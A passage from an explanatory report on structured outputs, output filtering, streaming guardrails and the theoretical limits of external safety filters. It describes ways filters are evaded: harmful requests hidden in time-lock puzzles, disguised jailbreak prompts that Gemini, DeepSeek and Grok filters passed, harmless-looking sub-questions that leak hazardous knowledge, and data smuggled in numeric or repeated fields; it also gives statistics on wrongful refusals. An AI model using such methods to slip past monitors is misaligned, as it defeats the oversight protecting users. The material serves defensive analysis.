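Given this proof, removing invalid tokens can't easily explain Ray's calendar result. Without enforcement, the model already produced valid output in all 200 cases, so there was almost nothing invalid to remove. If the prompts were the same, either the grammar also excluded some valid outputs, perhaps by fixing the spacing or field order, or the two set-ups differed in some other way. Ray did find that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which serving software ran the model.

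Studies still disagree on whether enforcing a schema makes a model less accurate. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reported that enforcement lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b by 4.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 25.3 points, while asking for JSON without enforcing it had a mixed effect. Yet Geng and colleagues found that enforcement raised the same Llama model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 1.5 to 3.7 points, depending on the framework. The effect on a given model therefore depends on the task, the schema and the software, and a developer has to measure it for each combination.

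The studies agree more on the remedy: let the model reason freely and enforce the format only on the final answer. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way, either by letting the model think first or by using a second call to reformat the answer. In a small test by Ray, this approach got 40.7% of answers right, compared with 26.8% when the software enforced the format from the start. Some developers instead add a "reasoning" field to the form. Private data can also appear in this field, so the receiving program should delete it before storing or displaying the answer.

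### How much can a form disclose?

A schema limits how much an output can disclose by limiting how many different outputs are possible. A field with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A UK phone number has ten digits after the initial zero, so identifying one of the 10¹⁰ possible numbers takes log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33 bits.

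| Field | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Status from a list of four | 4 | 2 bits |
| Amount in whole pence, from 0 to 5,000 | 5,001 | 12.3 bits |
| Note of 200 characters, each one of 95 on a standard keyboard | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 bits |

The note could therefore hold as much information as 39 phone numbers, or more if it can include accented letters and emoji. The status can't hold even one, even if an attacker controls the model's output. Unlike a detector's recall, this limit does not depend on test data. It holds as long as the validator works and the program passes on only the fields in the schema.

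A type check gives much weaker protection. The refund schema requires the amount to be a number between 0 and 50 but does not limit the decimal places. This makes 18.502079460018 valid, although the digits after 18.5 are the other customer's phone number. Storing the amount as a whole number of pence prevents this. Similarly, Ray's calendar schema required the duration to be an integer of at least 1, so 180 minutes passed. A list of 15, 30, 45 and 60 would have excluded 180, although the model could still have picked the wrong length.

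The retailer could replace the note with a closed list of 16 reasons, such as "arrived_broken" and "wrong_item", which carries at most 4 bits. The program would then write the sentence that the customer reads. This rules out the accidental leak in the third answer, because no reason on the list contains a phone number. However, the assistant could no longer explain an unusual case in its own words.

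Even a short list of allowed values can leak information over repeated requests. At 2 bits each, 17 answers could in principle encode a phone number, if someone had set up a code and could ask that often. Limiting the number of requests helps, but a single answer can be enough to reveal a small secret. If the assistant returns "needs_review" only for customers whom the retailer suspects of fraud, that status reveals the suspicion to anyone who knows the rule.

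### Permission is a separate check

The retailer's program should treat a valid refund form only as a proposal. Before paying, it should look up the order and check that it belongs to the customer making the request, that she paid at least the amount requested, and that she hasn't already been refunded. The schema can't do this because it contains no information about orders or customers. Validation also checks each answer separately, so ten valid refunds of 50 for the same mug would all pass.

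The same applies when a model calls other programs, known as tools. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* distinguishes JSON outputs, which control the format of Claude's response, from strict tool use, which guarantees that the inputs to a tool match its schema. A strict call to a refund tool will have an order number in the right format, but the order may be another customer's. The tool should take the customer's identity from her login, where the model can't change it, and give the model no field for entering it.

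The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, gives similar advice in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Under "excessive agency", it recommends that the receiving systems, rather than the model, decide whether an action is allowed. It also recommends giving the model only the tools and permissions it needs. For example, an assistant that handles small refunds should not have access to a tool that can change a customer's bank details.

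### Passing text to browsers, databases and tools

A free-text field can also cause harm when another program treats part of it as an instruction. OWASP's list calls this "improper output handling" and advises developers to trust a model's output no more than text typed by a user. It also advises them to make the output safe for each place it will be used, and the refund note could be used in several.

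**Web pages.** A browser treats text between angle brackets as a command, which may load a file or run a program. Valid JSON can still contain these commands, because angle brackets have no special meaning in JSON. The program therefore has to escape the note when it builds the page, which means replacing special characters with codes. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`, which the browser displays as `<`. OWASP also recommends a content security policy, a set of rules limiting which scripts the browser may run, in case the escaping fails.

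**Databases.** A program that builds a database command by pasting in the note can fail on a sentence as innocent as "The customer's mug broke", because the database reads the apostrophe as the end of the text. A hostile note could change what the command does. A parameterised query avoids both problems by sending the command and the values separately:

```sql
UPDATE refunds SET note = ? WHERE order_id = ?
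```

The database fixes the command's meaning before it receives the note, so it stores the note as plain text whatever the note contains. Parameters work only for values, so if the model may choose which column to sort by, the program should check that choice against a list of allowed column names.

A web address can carry data to whoever runs the site, and a browser usually fetches an image as soon as it displays the page. A reply with a customer's details in an image address could therefore disclose them before anyone clicks. The retailer can remove every address that isn't on its own site or its courier's. The program has to extract the site's name from the address and compare the whole name with the list of approved sites, because a hostile site's address can also contain an approved name. The list should leave out any site that forwards visitors to whatever address it is given. If the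 assistant only needs to link to a parcel's tracking page, the program can build the link from the order number and accept no addresses from the model.

A program that runs commands should choose each command from a fixed list and pass the model's text as a separate argument, just as a database query keeps values separate from commands. If another language model reads the text, escaping can't reliably stop it from treating the text as an instruction, because it receives instructions and data as the same kind of tokens. The second model's actions therefore need their own schema and permission check.

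## What changes when a filter handles millions of responses?

Even if a filter classifies almost every response correctly, most of the responses it flags can be harmless. Harmful responses are rare on most services, so even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones can produce far more false alarms than there are harmful responses.

### Why most alarms can be false

Let π be the share of exchanges that are harmful, r the filter's recall and f its false positive rate. The filter correctly flags π · r of all exchanges and wrongly flags (1 − π) · f, so:

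precision = π · r / (π · r + (1 − π) · f)

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The false positive rate is close to the refusal rate Anthropic measured for its latest weapons classifiers; the other numbers are invented. The filter flags 95 of the harmful exchanges and about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 95 ÷ 5,095, or 1.9%.

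The same filter would look excellent on a benchmark in which half the exchanges are harmful:

| Harmful exchanges in 10 million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 4,750,000 | 2,500 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,995 | 65.5% |
| 100 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |

Better recall would barely raise precision in the last row. A filter that caught all 100 harmful exchanges would still reach only 2.0%. For half of the original filter's flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000, less than a fiftieth of the original rate.

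### What a false alarm costs

Whether a precision of 2% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the system only blocks the response, it wrongly blocks one harmless exchange in 2,000 and correctly blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones. Those errors are worth accepting to stop instructions for making a nerve agent, but not to stop rude jokes.

Wrongful refusals also tend to repeat. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, warns that resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal, as does continuing the conversation without removing or rephrasing the message that triggered the first. A toxicologist whose legitimate question is refused may therefore lose the whole conversation.

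False alarms are easier to tolerate when the response to a flag is milder. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when one model's classifiers decline a request, another Claude model can usually answer it. Tech Jacks Solutions reported in June 2026 that, in Anthropic's early data, Claude Fable 5's classifiers triggered such a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Constantin reported that Anthropic still loosened the model's biology safeguards two months later.

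Some customers need different settings. A transcription service for psychiatrists, for example, will handle descriptions of self-harm every day. Microsoft lets customers of many of its hosted models choose how severe content must be before the filter blocks it, but customers must apply for approval to switch the filter off. These settings apply to a whole deployment (a model the customer has set up for a particular use), so a user can't use them to appeal a single refusal.

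Low precision makes human review slow. At three minutes per case, reviewers would spend about 255 hours on the 5,095 flags, or 2.7 hours for each harmful exchange they found. A second classifier can shorten the queue. If it confirmed 90% of the harmful cases and wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless ones, about 86 harmful and 50 harmless cases would remain, a precision of 63%. But the first classifier already misclassified these harmless cases, so they are probably harder than average. If the second classifier wrongly confirmed 20% of them, 1,000 harmless cases would remain and precision would be 8%.

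Account penalties need the strongest evidence. Suppose the 10 million exchanges come from 50,000 users with 200 exchanges each. If false flags fell at random, about 9.5% of harmless users would get at least one. Suspending users after one flag would therefore affect more than 4,700 harmless users, while requiring three flags would reduce that number to about eight.

However, false flags are concentrated among certain users. A toxicologist whose harmless questions trigger the filter 2% of the time has a 76% chance of at least three flags in 200 exchanges. Counting flags therefore protects most users but not the specialists whom the filter wrongly flags most often. A person should read the conversations before the company suspends anyone.

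Anthropic's billing rules are a small-scale example of a penalty that accounts for error rates. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests to its Fable models that it blocks before any output. It charges only for blocks by its classifiers for biology, distillation (using one model's outputs to train another) and frontier AI development, which had the lowest false positive rates among its classifiers as of September 2026.

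### How many documents still leak

A redaction filter has the opposite problem. Personal data may appear in almost every document, so most of its flags can be correct, but one miss is enough to expose somebody. If a document contains n identifiers and the filter catches each with probability r, independently of the others, then:

P(at least one missed) = 1 − rⁿ

With a recall of 98% and ten identifiers, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%.

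| Recall per identifier | 1 identifier | 10 identifiers | 50 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| 98% | 2.0% | 18.3% | 63.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Real errors are not independent, because they share causes. A detector that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it throughout the document, and a bad scan can make it miss every identifier on a page. Some kinds of identifier are also harder to detect than others. The system that Minko and colleagues tested uses fixed rules for phone, card and tax numbers and a trained model for names and addresses. On synthetic Russian text, no version of the full system had an F1 above 75.7 for names or 68.7 for addresses, although the test counted a detection as correct only if its boundaries were exact.

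If documents contain ten identifiers each and average recall is 98%, the filter misses 0.2 identifiers per document on average, however the errors are distributed. If no document had more than one miss, 20% of documents would leak. If the filter missed all ten identifiers in some documents and none in the others, only 2% would leak, but those documents would go out with all ten identifiers still in them. The 18.3% figure is therefore near the top of the possible range.

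When a filter's errors cluster by kind of identifier, more documents can leak than the formula predicts. In ManpowerGroup's test, the design without a name model missed one item in nine. If its misses had been independent, about 65% of the résumés would have leaked something, but all of them did, because the missed item was always the referee's name. A company should therefore count the documents that leak instead of calculating the number from average recall.

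### Checking an answer while the user reads it

Chat services usually stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. A filter can instead check the whole answer at once, but then the user sees nothing until the check is complete. At 60 tokens a second, a 600-token answer takes ten seconds to write. F5, a network-security company, offers a service that works this way for several model providers.

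The alternative is to check the text as it arrives, which Lenin and colleagues say adds two kinds of error to the usual ones. The filter may stop an answer that looked dangerous at the start but would have remained safe, or it may stop an answer only after the user has received the harmful part. Their guard, HaloGuard 2.0, takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer when it handles 64 answers at once on one H100 processor, which adds about 0.2 seconds of computation over a 600-token answer. Most of the delay comes from waiting for enough text to judge.

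Many systems release a response in pieces, checking each piece first. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, gives a default size of 200 tokens per piece. If the model generates 60 tokens a second, the user would wait 3.3 seconds for the first piece, plus the time for the check. Pieces of 50 tokens would shorten the 3.3 seconds to 0.8, but the filter would have to run four times as often and would have less context each time.

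NVIDIA's default, however, is to send each piece to the user before checking it. If a piece fails the check, the stream ends with an error message, but the user keeps the text already sent. The retailer's message about a parcel is much shorter than 200 tokens, so the customer would receive all of it, including the other customer's phone number, before the filter runs. A developer has to change a setting to make the check come first.

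Even when the check comes first, an identifier may be split between two pieces, so NVIDIA's software includes the last 50 tokens of each piece in the next check. After checking tokens 1 to 200, it checks tokens 151 to 400 but sends only tokens 201 to 400. If the phone number 020 7946 0018 begins in one piece and ends in the next, the second check covers the whole number and can block the rest.

But the user already has "020 7946", which leaves only 10,000 possible numbers. To prevent this, the system would also have to hold back the end of each piece until it had checked the next one. Holding back 50 tokens would delay the output by a little under a second at 60 tokens a second. Neither method helps if the clue that makes a number recognisable came 300 tokens earlier.

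Small pieces make such splits more common. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks. The phone number has 13 characters, including spaces, so if it were equally likely to start at any position, it would cross a boundary between 50-character pieces in 12 of 50 cases, or 24%. Small pieces also require more calls to the filter, with 60 needed for an answer of 3,000 characters. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which documents a tool that passes model output to Amazon's filter, describes a trade-off between faster blocking and fewer calls.

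By default, Amazon and Microsoft check text before releasing it, but both offer an asynchronous mode that releases text immediately and checks it in the background. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that its asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information. This follows from the design, since a filter can't redact text the user already has.

In Microsoft's asynchronous mode, the warning arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, according to the documentation page *Content streaming*. In the page's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter result that stops the stream covers nearly 1,000 characters. Microsoft advises developers who choose this mode to redact text already on the screen. Redaction may work if the user has not yet read the text, but it cannot undo a refund a program has paid or a sentence a voice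 assistant has spoken.

In 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the asynchronous mode as a preview for customers with special approval. By April 2026 it was open to all customers. Developers may use it simply to make an application feel faster. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a programming toolkit, addresses complaints that text arrives slowly and "in big chunks". It recommends a solution from users, switching to the asynchronous filter, which also means that text is no longer checked before delivery.

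A filter can sometimes avoid the choice by holding back only suspicious text. The *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* for the Drupal web publishing system passes text through until a specified start marker appears. It then holds everything until a stop marker and replaces the held text with a message. If no stop marker appears within 8,192 bytes, the filter processes what it has, which limits how much text it holds. A phone-number filter could similarly release words immediately and hold each run of digits until it ends.

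### When the filter doesn't answer

A filter that runs as a separate service can crash, lose its connection or take too long. The system must then either release the response unchecked, known as failing open, or withhold it, known as failing closed. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, its service fails open, so a request still completes if the content filter is down or can't finish in time. The application that sent the request has to check for an error message inside the response to detect that it wasn't filtered. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, makes the opposite choice in a product that uses Microsoft's filter. By default, the product waits five seconds and then rejects the request, but developers can set it to fail open.

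Heavy traffic can cause such failures even when nothing is broken. Minko and colleagues' filter took about 20 milliseconds to check a single request, but its median time rose to 480 milliseconds under heavy load, even with the fastest software they tried. With one software set-up, an older model, GLiNER2, failed on 12.95% of requests under load, and 5% of requests took two seconds or longer. It had no failures with two other set-ups. If a developer chooses a timeout from tests on an idle machine, many checks may therefore time out when traffic is heavy.

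Whether an unavailable filter should fail open (release responses unchecked) or fail closed (withhold them) depends on how common the harm is. If the filter is unavailable for 0.1% of the 10 million exchanges, failing open releases 10,000 unchecked responses. If 100 of the 10 million exchanges are harmful, the expected number of harmful responses released is 0.1. Failing closed would withhold about 10,000 harmless responses, twice as many as the filter wrongly blocks in normal operation. But if every response is a document full of personal data, failing open releases 10,000 unredacted documents.

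The calculation for rare harms also assumes that failures are unrelated to the requests. An attacker could wait for an outage or send requests that take unusually long to check. A service that faces determined attackers should therefore fail closed, at least for its most dangerous categories. A retailer could instead fall back on a simpler filter, such as regular expressions on its own server, or send a fixed reply that contains no model output.

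Ordinary monitoring may miss both unchecked responses and wrongful refusals. Web services mark each reply with a status code, and 200 means success. Microsoft's service returns this code with unfiltered responses, and Anthropic's returns it when classifiers have stopped a response. In a batch of requests, Anthropic's system also lists a refused request as "succeeded". A company that counts only error codes could therefore fail to notice that its filter checks nothing or refuses every tenth customer.

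### What the logs keep

Engineers need records to investigate errors and answer complaints, but a log of everything a filter has caught is also a collection of the company's most sensitive text. If the retailer's filter removes a phone number from a reply and then logs "removed 020 7946 0018", it has moved the leak to a log that more employees may be able to read. The unfiltered reply may also remain in the records of the model server, the filter service and any program in between.

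Microsoft says it doesn't store prompts or completions for content filtering, though it treats abuse monitoring separately. Its customers may still keep their own copies.

For most purposes, a log needs only the category, the score, the threshold, the filter's version and the action taken. To tell whether the same phone number keeps appearing, a developer might also store a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the number. But there are only about 10¹⁰ possible UK phone numbers, so a computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in about ten seconds and find the one that matches the hash. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret stored elsewhere, prevents this search as long as the secret is safe.

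Appeals are harder when logs leave out the text of exchanges, because a reviewer can't judge a refusal without reading what was said. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text of flagged exchanges and of a small random sample for a short time, and to let only reviewers read it.

### When the traffic changes

Developers set thresholds using past traffic, so a filter's error rates can change when the traffic does. Suppose the retailer starts to sell garden chemicals, and questions about them make up 1% of its exchanges. If the filter wrongly flags 5% of these questions and 0.05% of all others, its overall false positive rate doubles to about 0.1%. About half of all false alarms then affect customers asking about garden chemicals. Reflection AI's monitor for cyber misuse likewise had very different false positive rates on two sets of harmless sessions.

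A filter's flag rate is easy to track because it requires no labeling. With about 5,095 flags in every 10 million exchanges, chance alone would move the count by around 70, so the retailer would quickly notice the extra flags from gardeners. But the count reveals little about missed harm. If recall fell from 95% to 50%, the filter would raise only 45 fewer flags, which could easily be chance. Tracking the rate separately for each language, product and model version would reveal more of the false alarms, but not the misses.

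### Estimating what the filter missed

The direct way to find misses is to have people read a random sample of the responses that the filter passed. This works well for common errors. If 18.3% of redacted documents leak something, a sample of 1,000 gives an estimate accurate to within about 2.4 percentage points.

Reading a random sample of the exchanges a filter passes gives a poor estimate of recall when harmful exchanges are rare. In the example with 100 harmful exchanges, the filter misses five among almost 10 million that it passes, so reviewers would have to read about two million exchanges to find one on average. If they read 10,000 and find nothing, the true rate of misses could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. (When a random sample of n contains no cases, 3/n is roughly the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.) At that rate, the filter would miss 3,000 harmful exchanges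 in 10 million, and its recall would be 3% rather than 95%.

Reviewers can do better by reading more of the exchanges that scored just below the threshold. If Nₕ exchanges fall in a score band h, and reviewers read nₕ of them at random and find mₕ misses, the estimated total is:

M = Σₕ Nₕ · mₕ / nₕ

Suppose reviewers read 5,000 of the 20,000 exchanges closest to the threshold and find one miss. They would then estimate four misses in that band. For the remaining 9.97 million exchanges, they still have to rely on a small sample, so they would find almost none of the harmful exchanges with very low scores, which may include the most skilful attacks.

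A second detector can also help estimate how many cases the first one missed, if it works differently and runs on the same traffic. Anthropic had Claude assess finished conversations, and this found misuse that its other methods had missed. If one detector finds n₁ real cases, another finds n₂, and k cases are found by both, the estimated total is n₁ · n₂ / k. With 95 cases, 80 cases and 76 in common, the estimate is 100, which implies that the first detector missed five. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations.

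The formula assumes that the detectors' misses are unrelated. If both miss the same well-disguised requests, the estimate is too low. Developers can partly check for this by adding known harmful examples to a test copy of the traffic and counting how many each detector catches, though this measures recall only for kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of.

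## Can a filter outside the model ever be sufficient?

Better data and more computation could remove many filter errors, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some will always remain. They prove one theorem about prompt filters and another about output filters, and conclude that a filter without access to a model's internals cannot make the model safe.

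### Prompts that take too long to read

In the prompt theorem, the ordinary user is a program G that writes harmless prompts, and the attacker is a program G′. The filter's developers can send prompts to the model and study its replies, but they can't see its weights. The filter must accept almost all of G's prompts, because otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything. It must also run much faster than the model, as most guard models do.

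Ball and colleagues prove that for every G with sufficiently varied prompts, there exist an attacker G′ and a model M′ with two properties. The attacker's prompts make M′ produce harmful outputs, and no fast filter can tell those prompts from G's. If M′ can take about t steps per token, a fast filter is one that takes far fewer than t^ε steps, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. For every such filter F:

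P(F accepts a prompt from G′) ≈ P(F accepts a prompt from G)

A filter that accepts 99.9% of ordinary prompts therefore also accepts about 99.9% of the attacker's prompts. If ε were 0.5 and t were a trillion, this would apply to filters that take far fewer than a million steps.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a set number of steps, one after another. In the best-known kind, the solver squares a number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The number n is the product of two secret primes. For example, starting from 2 with n = 77 and t = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11, and so can replace this exponent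 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16.

With primes hundreds of digits long, other people can't find the shortcut. Extra processors don't help much, because each squaring starts from the result of the one before. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, but cryptographers have relied on that assumption for decades. A large quantum computer would break this kind of puzzle, though perhaps not some newer kinds.

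In the proof, the attacker's prompt looks ordinary but contains a harmful request hidden in a puzzle. M′ has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. M′ then answers the hidden request as a model would if asked openly. An output filter would therefore receive an ordinary harmful answer, so the prompt theorem alone is not an argument against output filters.

### Harm that nobody can see in the text

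For the output theorem, let H(z) be the harm that an output z eventually does, with zero for a harmless output. For every model M with sufficiently varied outputs, and every measure H, there exist a similar model M′ and a similar measure H′ such that:

- H′(z) = H(z) for almost every output z of M
- the outputs of M′ are harmful according to H′
- no efficient filter can tell the outputs of M′ from those of M.

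Here the filter may use more computation than the model, but it has far less time than H′, which represents the world's eventual judgement of whether an output is harmful. M′ locks harmful content inside a puzzle in outputs that look like M's, and H′ counts an output as harmful if solving the puzzle reveals that content. Ball and colleagues therefore choose the definition of harm along with the model. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

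The retailer's phone-number rule is easy to enforce. If the retailer defines a leak as any number in a reply that matches another customer's record, the filter can calculate H with a quick lookup. The theorem shows only that the filter would fail under some other definition of harm. A malformed refund form is just as easy to catch, because the schema defines the error and the payment program doesn't run the hours of computation needed to decode a hidden message.

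A known recipe for a poison is harder to filter. If the model writes it in plain words, a chemist can recognise it within minutes, so a classifier that misses it has made an ordinary mistake. The theorem becomes relevant if the model disguises the recipe for someone who knows how to recover it, or if nobody can tell that a new procedure is dangerous without trying it.

Both theorems also assume that the text can vary enough to encode a puzzle. A refund status chosen from a list of four carries at most 2 bits of information, while a puzzle with numbers of the usual cryptographic size needs thousands of bits. A strict schema can therefore make the text too limited to encode one.

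### From "there exists" to "always"

In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the ICLR version of their paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues again conclude that external filters can't achieve safety. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) extends the result to any filter-based system and any future technology.

The theorems don't support so broad a conclusion because they establish only that filters fail for some model, not for every model. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) make the same point in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, who co-wrote the paper. They explain that M′ is a newly built wrapper around an honest model, so the prompt theorem doesn't show that attackers can defeat the safeguards of any particular deployed model.

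Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body may have to filter a model without seeing the model's internals. Its filter would then have to work for every model, and one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. A regulator therefore can't certify a filter as safe for every model, and a company that distrusts its model's supplier has the same problem. But a developer that trained its own model needs a filter only for that model, and the theorem doesn't rule one out.

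The authors also argue that contrived weaknesses can become real threats. They cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that looked like a theoretical edge case until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. There is some evidence that this happens with filters too. According to Quanta Magazine, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues disguised forbidden requests so that the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok let them through, and the models then decoded and answered them.

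Ball and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 1,097 jailbreak prompts and two small guard models from 2024. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of the prompts and ShieldGemma missed 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts in ways that a capable model can undo, Llama Guard 2 missed between 66% and 88%, depending on the disguise. These disguises are not time-lock puzzles, and a better filter could learn to undo them. The experiment shows that weak filters are easy to fool, which is a different problem from the one in the proof.

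### How capable must a filter be?

The 2026 paper concludes that filtering takes about as much computation as the model itself, and that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. The prompt theorem supports only part of this. It shows that a filter much faster than the model fails in the worst case, but not that an equally powerful one would succeed.

Marinov and Fitzgerald give three reasons for not considering filters as powerful as the model. If a developer had a trusted filter as capable as the model, it could use the filter instead of the model. If the filter were not trusted, aligning it would be as hard as aligning the model. And the theorem doesn't cover such filters, which might work or might be fooled by inputs designed for them. The first two reasons are not decisive, because a large filter that can output only a score has far fewer ways to do harm than a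 model that writes text, even if both have the same abilities.

The proof depends on how long the filter can run, not on its size. A time-lock puzzle takes a fixed number of sequential steps to solve, so a filter with ten times as many parameters would gain nothing unless it also ran for long enough. Size may matter more for ordinary disguises, which a more capable filter is more likely to recognise.

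For outputs, Ball and colleagues compare the filter with whoever receives the text, since that is where the harm happens. A payment program that reads three fields has very little power to uncover a hidden message. But a determined attacker can spend days on one reply, longer than any chat service could spend checking each one.

Ball and colleagues' conclusion also suggests that filters with access to the model's internals might succeed where others fail. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues for this approach because external guards lack this access. But the theorems do not show that internal access is enough, and *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. On one group of harmful requests, with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, Qwen3Guard caught 55% of those the model refused but only 26% of those it answered. Probes that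 read the model's activations showed the same pattern.

Adding more filters didn't help much either. At the same 1% rate, the best single monitor let through 153 of 344 harmful requests, while a combination of all seven let through 184. Filters with different designs can miss the same requests, so adding a second filter may not catch what the first one missed.

### When the meaning depends on the reader

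Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They distinguish syntactic rules, which concern the characters in a text (such as "contains no word from this list"), from semantic rules, which concern its meaning (such as "gives no instructions for a crime").

A filter provably can't enforce a semantic rule from the output alone if the model can transform its text on request and the reader can reverse the transformation. Suppose a rule forbids the answer "red" and permits "blue", but the user has had the model swap the two words. "Blue" now gives the user the forbidden answer. A filter that doesn't know whether the words were swapped must forbid "blue" as well. The same argument applies to any other permitted text, so the filter has to forbid everything or nothing.

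This proof doesn't depend on a puzzle or on limits to the filter's computing power, but it assumes that the reader has information that the filter lacks. It also counts a text as forbidden if somebody might be able to decode it into something forbidden, even though "blue" reveals nothing about the forbidden answer if the model made no swap. A filter that also reads the prompt may find the instruction to swap, and Anthropic's red-teaming showed that disguising answers can make a model much less accurate. The proof is sound for a filter that reads only the output, because such a filter can't rule out a hidden meaning.

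### Harmless pieces that add up

A user may not need to disguise anything if each part of a harmful result is harmless alone. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Its individual functions can be benign. Backup software, for instance, also encrypts files. A filter that checks each answer separately has no good reason to block any of them.

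Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much information leaks this way. They gave a small model multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. It asked a larger model related questions that looked harmless, and then used the replies to answer the original question. Llama Guard 3 screened both the prompts and the replies. If p₀ is the probability that the small model gave the correct answer beforehand and p₁ is the probability afterwards, the leakage is:

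L = p₁ · ln(p₁ / p₀)

A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leakage of 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the small model is still very unlikely to give the answer.

With Mistral-7B as the small model, the harmless-looking questions produced average leakage of 0.95 on biology and 0.48 on chemistry, compared with 0.43 and 0.32 for an established jailbreak method. The difference on chemistry was not statistically significant for Mistral, but it was for the other small model, Llama-8B. A typical attack had six exchanges, and the harmless-looking questions triggered the filter about 0.3 times per attack, compared with 1.15 times in biology and 2.07 in chemistry for the jailbreaks. These results show that filters miss combined disclosures, but not how dangerous those disclosures are, because picking the right answer from a list is much easier than making a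 weapon.

Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting the total expected leakage over a fixed number of questions. Their system withholds some answers at random, more often when an answer could reveal more. They prove that any such limit makes the model less useful, because a biology student needs many of the same facts as an attacker. The limit also depends on counting all of one person's questions together, which is difficult if that person has several accounts.

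### Does more filtering reach a floor?

Dutt and colleagues ran an experiment to look for this kind of limit. Their filters could request up to 1, 4, 16 or 64 replies to each prompt and had to deliver one. The prompts came from a set of cybersecurity scenarios and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The simplest filter gave each reply a risk score based on keywords and delivered the one with the lowest score. The table shows the share of delivered replies that were harmful according to the researchers' labels.

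| Model | 1 reply | Up to 16 replies | Up to 64 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70B | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120B | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues also tried a filter that considered the length of each reply, one that first estimated a normal level of risk, and a layered one that looked for signs of exploits and procedures. They report that harmful output levelled off above zero for every model and filter, at a level they call a "harm floor".

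The results do not establish a floor for the harmful share. In all nine combinations of model and filter with published figures, it fell by another 2 or 3 percentage points between 16 and 64 replies, though more slowly than before. The researchers' theorem for one class of filters gives a lower bound proportional to d/m, where d measures the complexity of the harmful category and m is the number of queries. That bound approaches zero as m grows.

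The filters were also weak. If every prompt had a 42% chance of a harmful reply and the filter recognised harm perfectly, all 16 replies would be harmful only about once in a million prompts (0.42¹⁶). The measured rate was 28%, so either the filter often failed to recognise harm or the model answered some prompts harmfully almost every time. In the second case, an ordinary output filter could have blocked the reply, but these filters had to return one of the 16.

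Dutt and colleagues also used keywords to decide which replies counted as harmful, relying on signs such as exploit terms and step-by-step instructions. These rules could label a harmless lesson as harmful and miss a dangerous answer in unusual words. The researchers acknowledge that they used them instead of human judgments. Their experiment shows that using crude filters to choose among replies leaves many that are harmful by equally crude labels, but it gives little evidence about how many harmful replies a good classifier would leave.

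### What the output alone can settle

A perfect filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden. If there is such an algorithm, the filter can run it. Conversely, anyone with a perfect filter could decide whether a text is forbidden by finding a prompt that can produce it and checking whether the filter blocks it.

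Some rules fail this test. Suppose a rule forbids programs that would delete a user's files, and a model writes a program that runs a long calculation and deletes the files if the calculation ends. To judge every such program correctly, a filter would have to determine which calculations end. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

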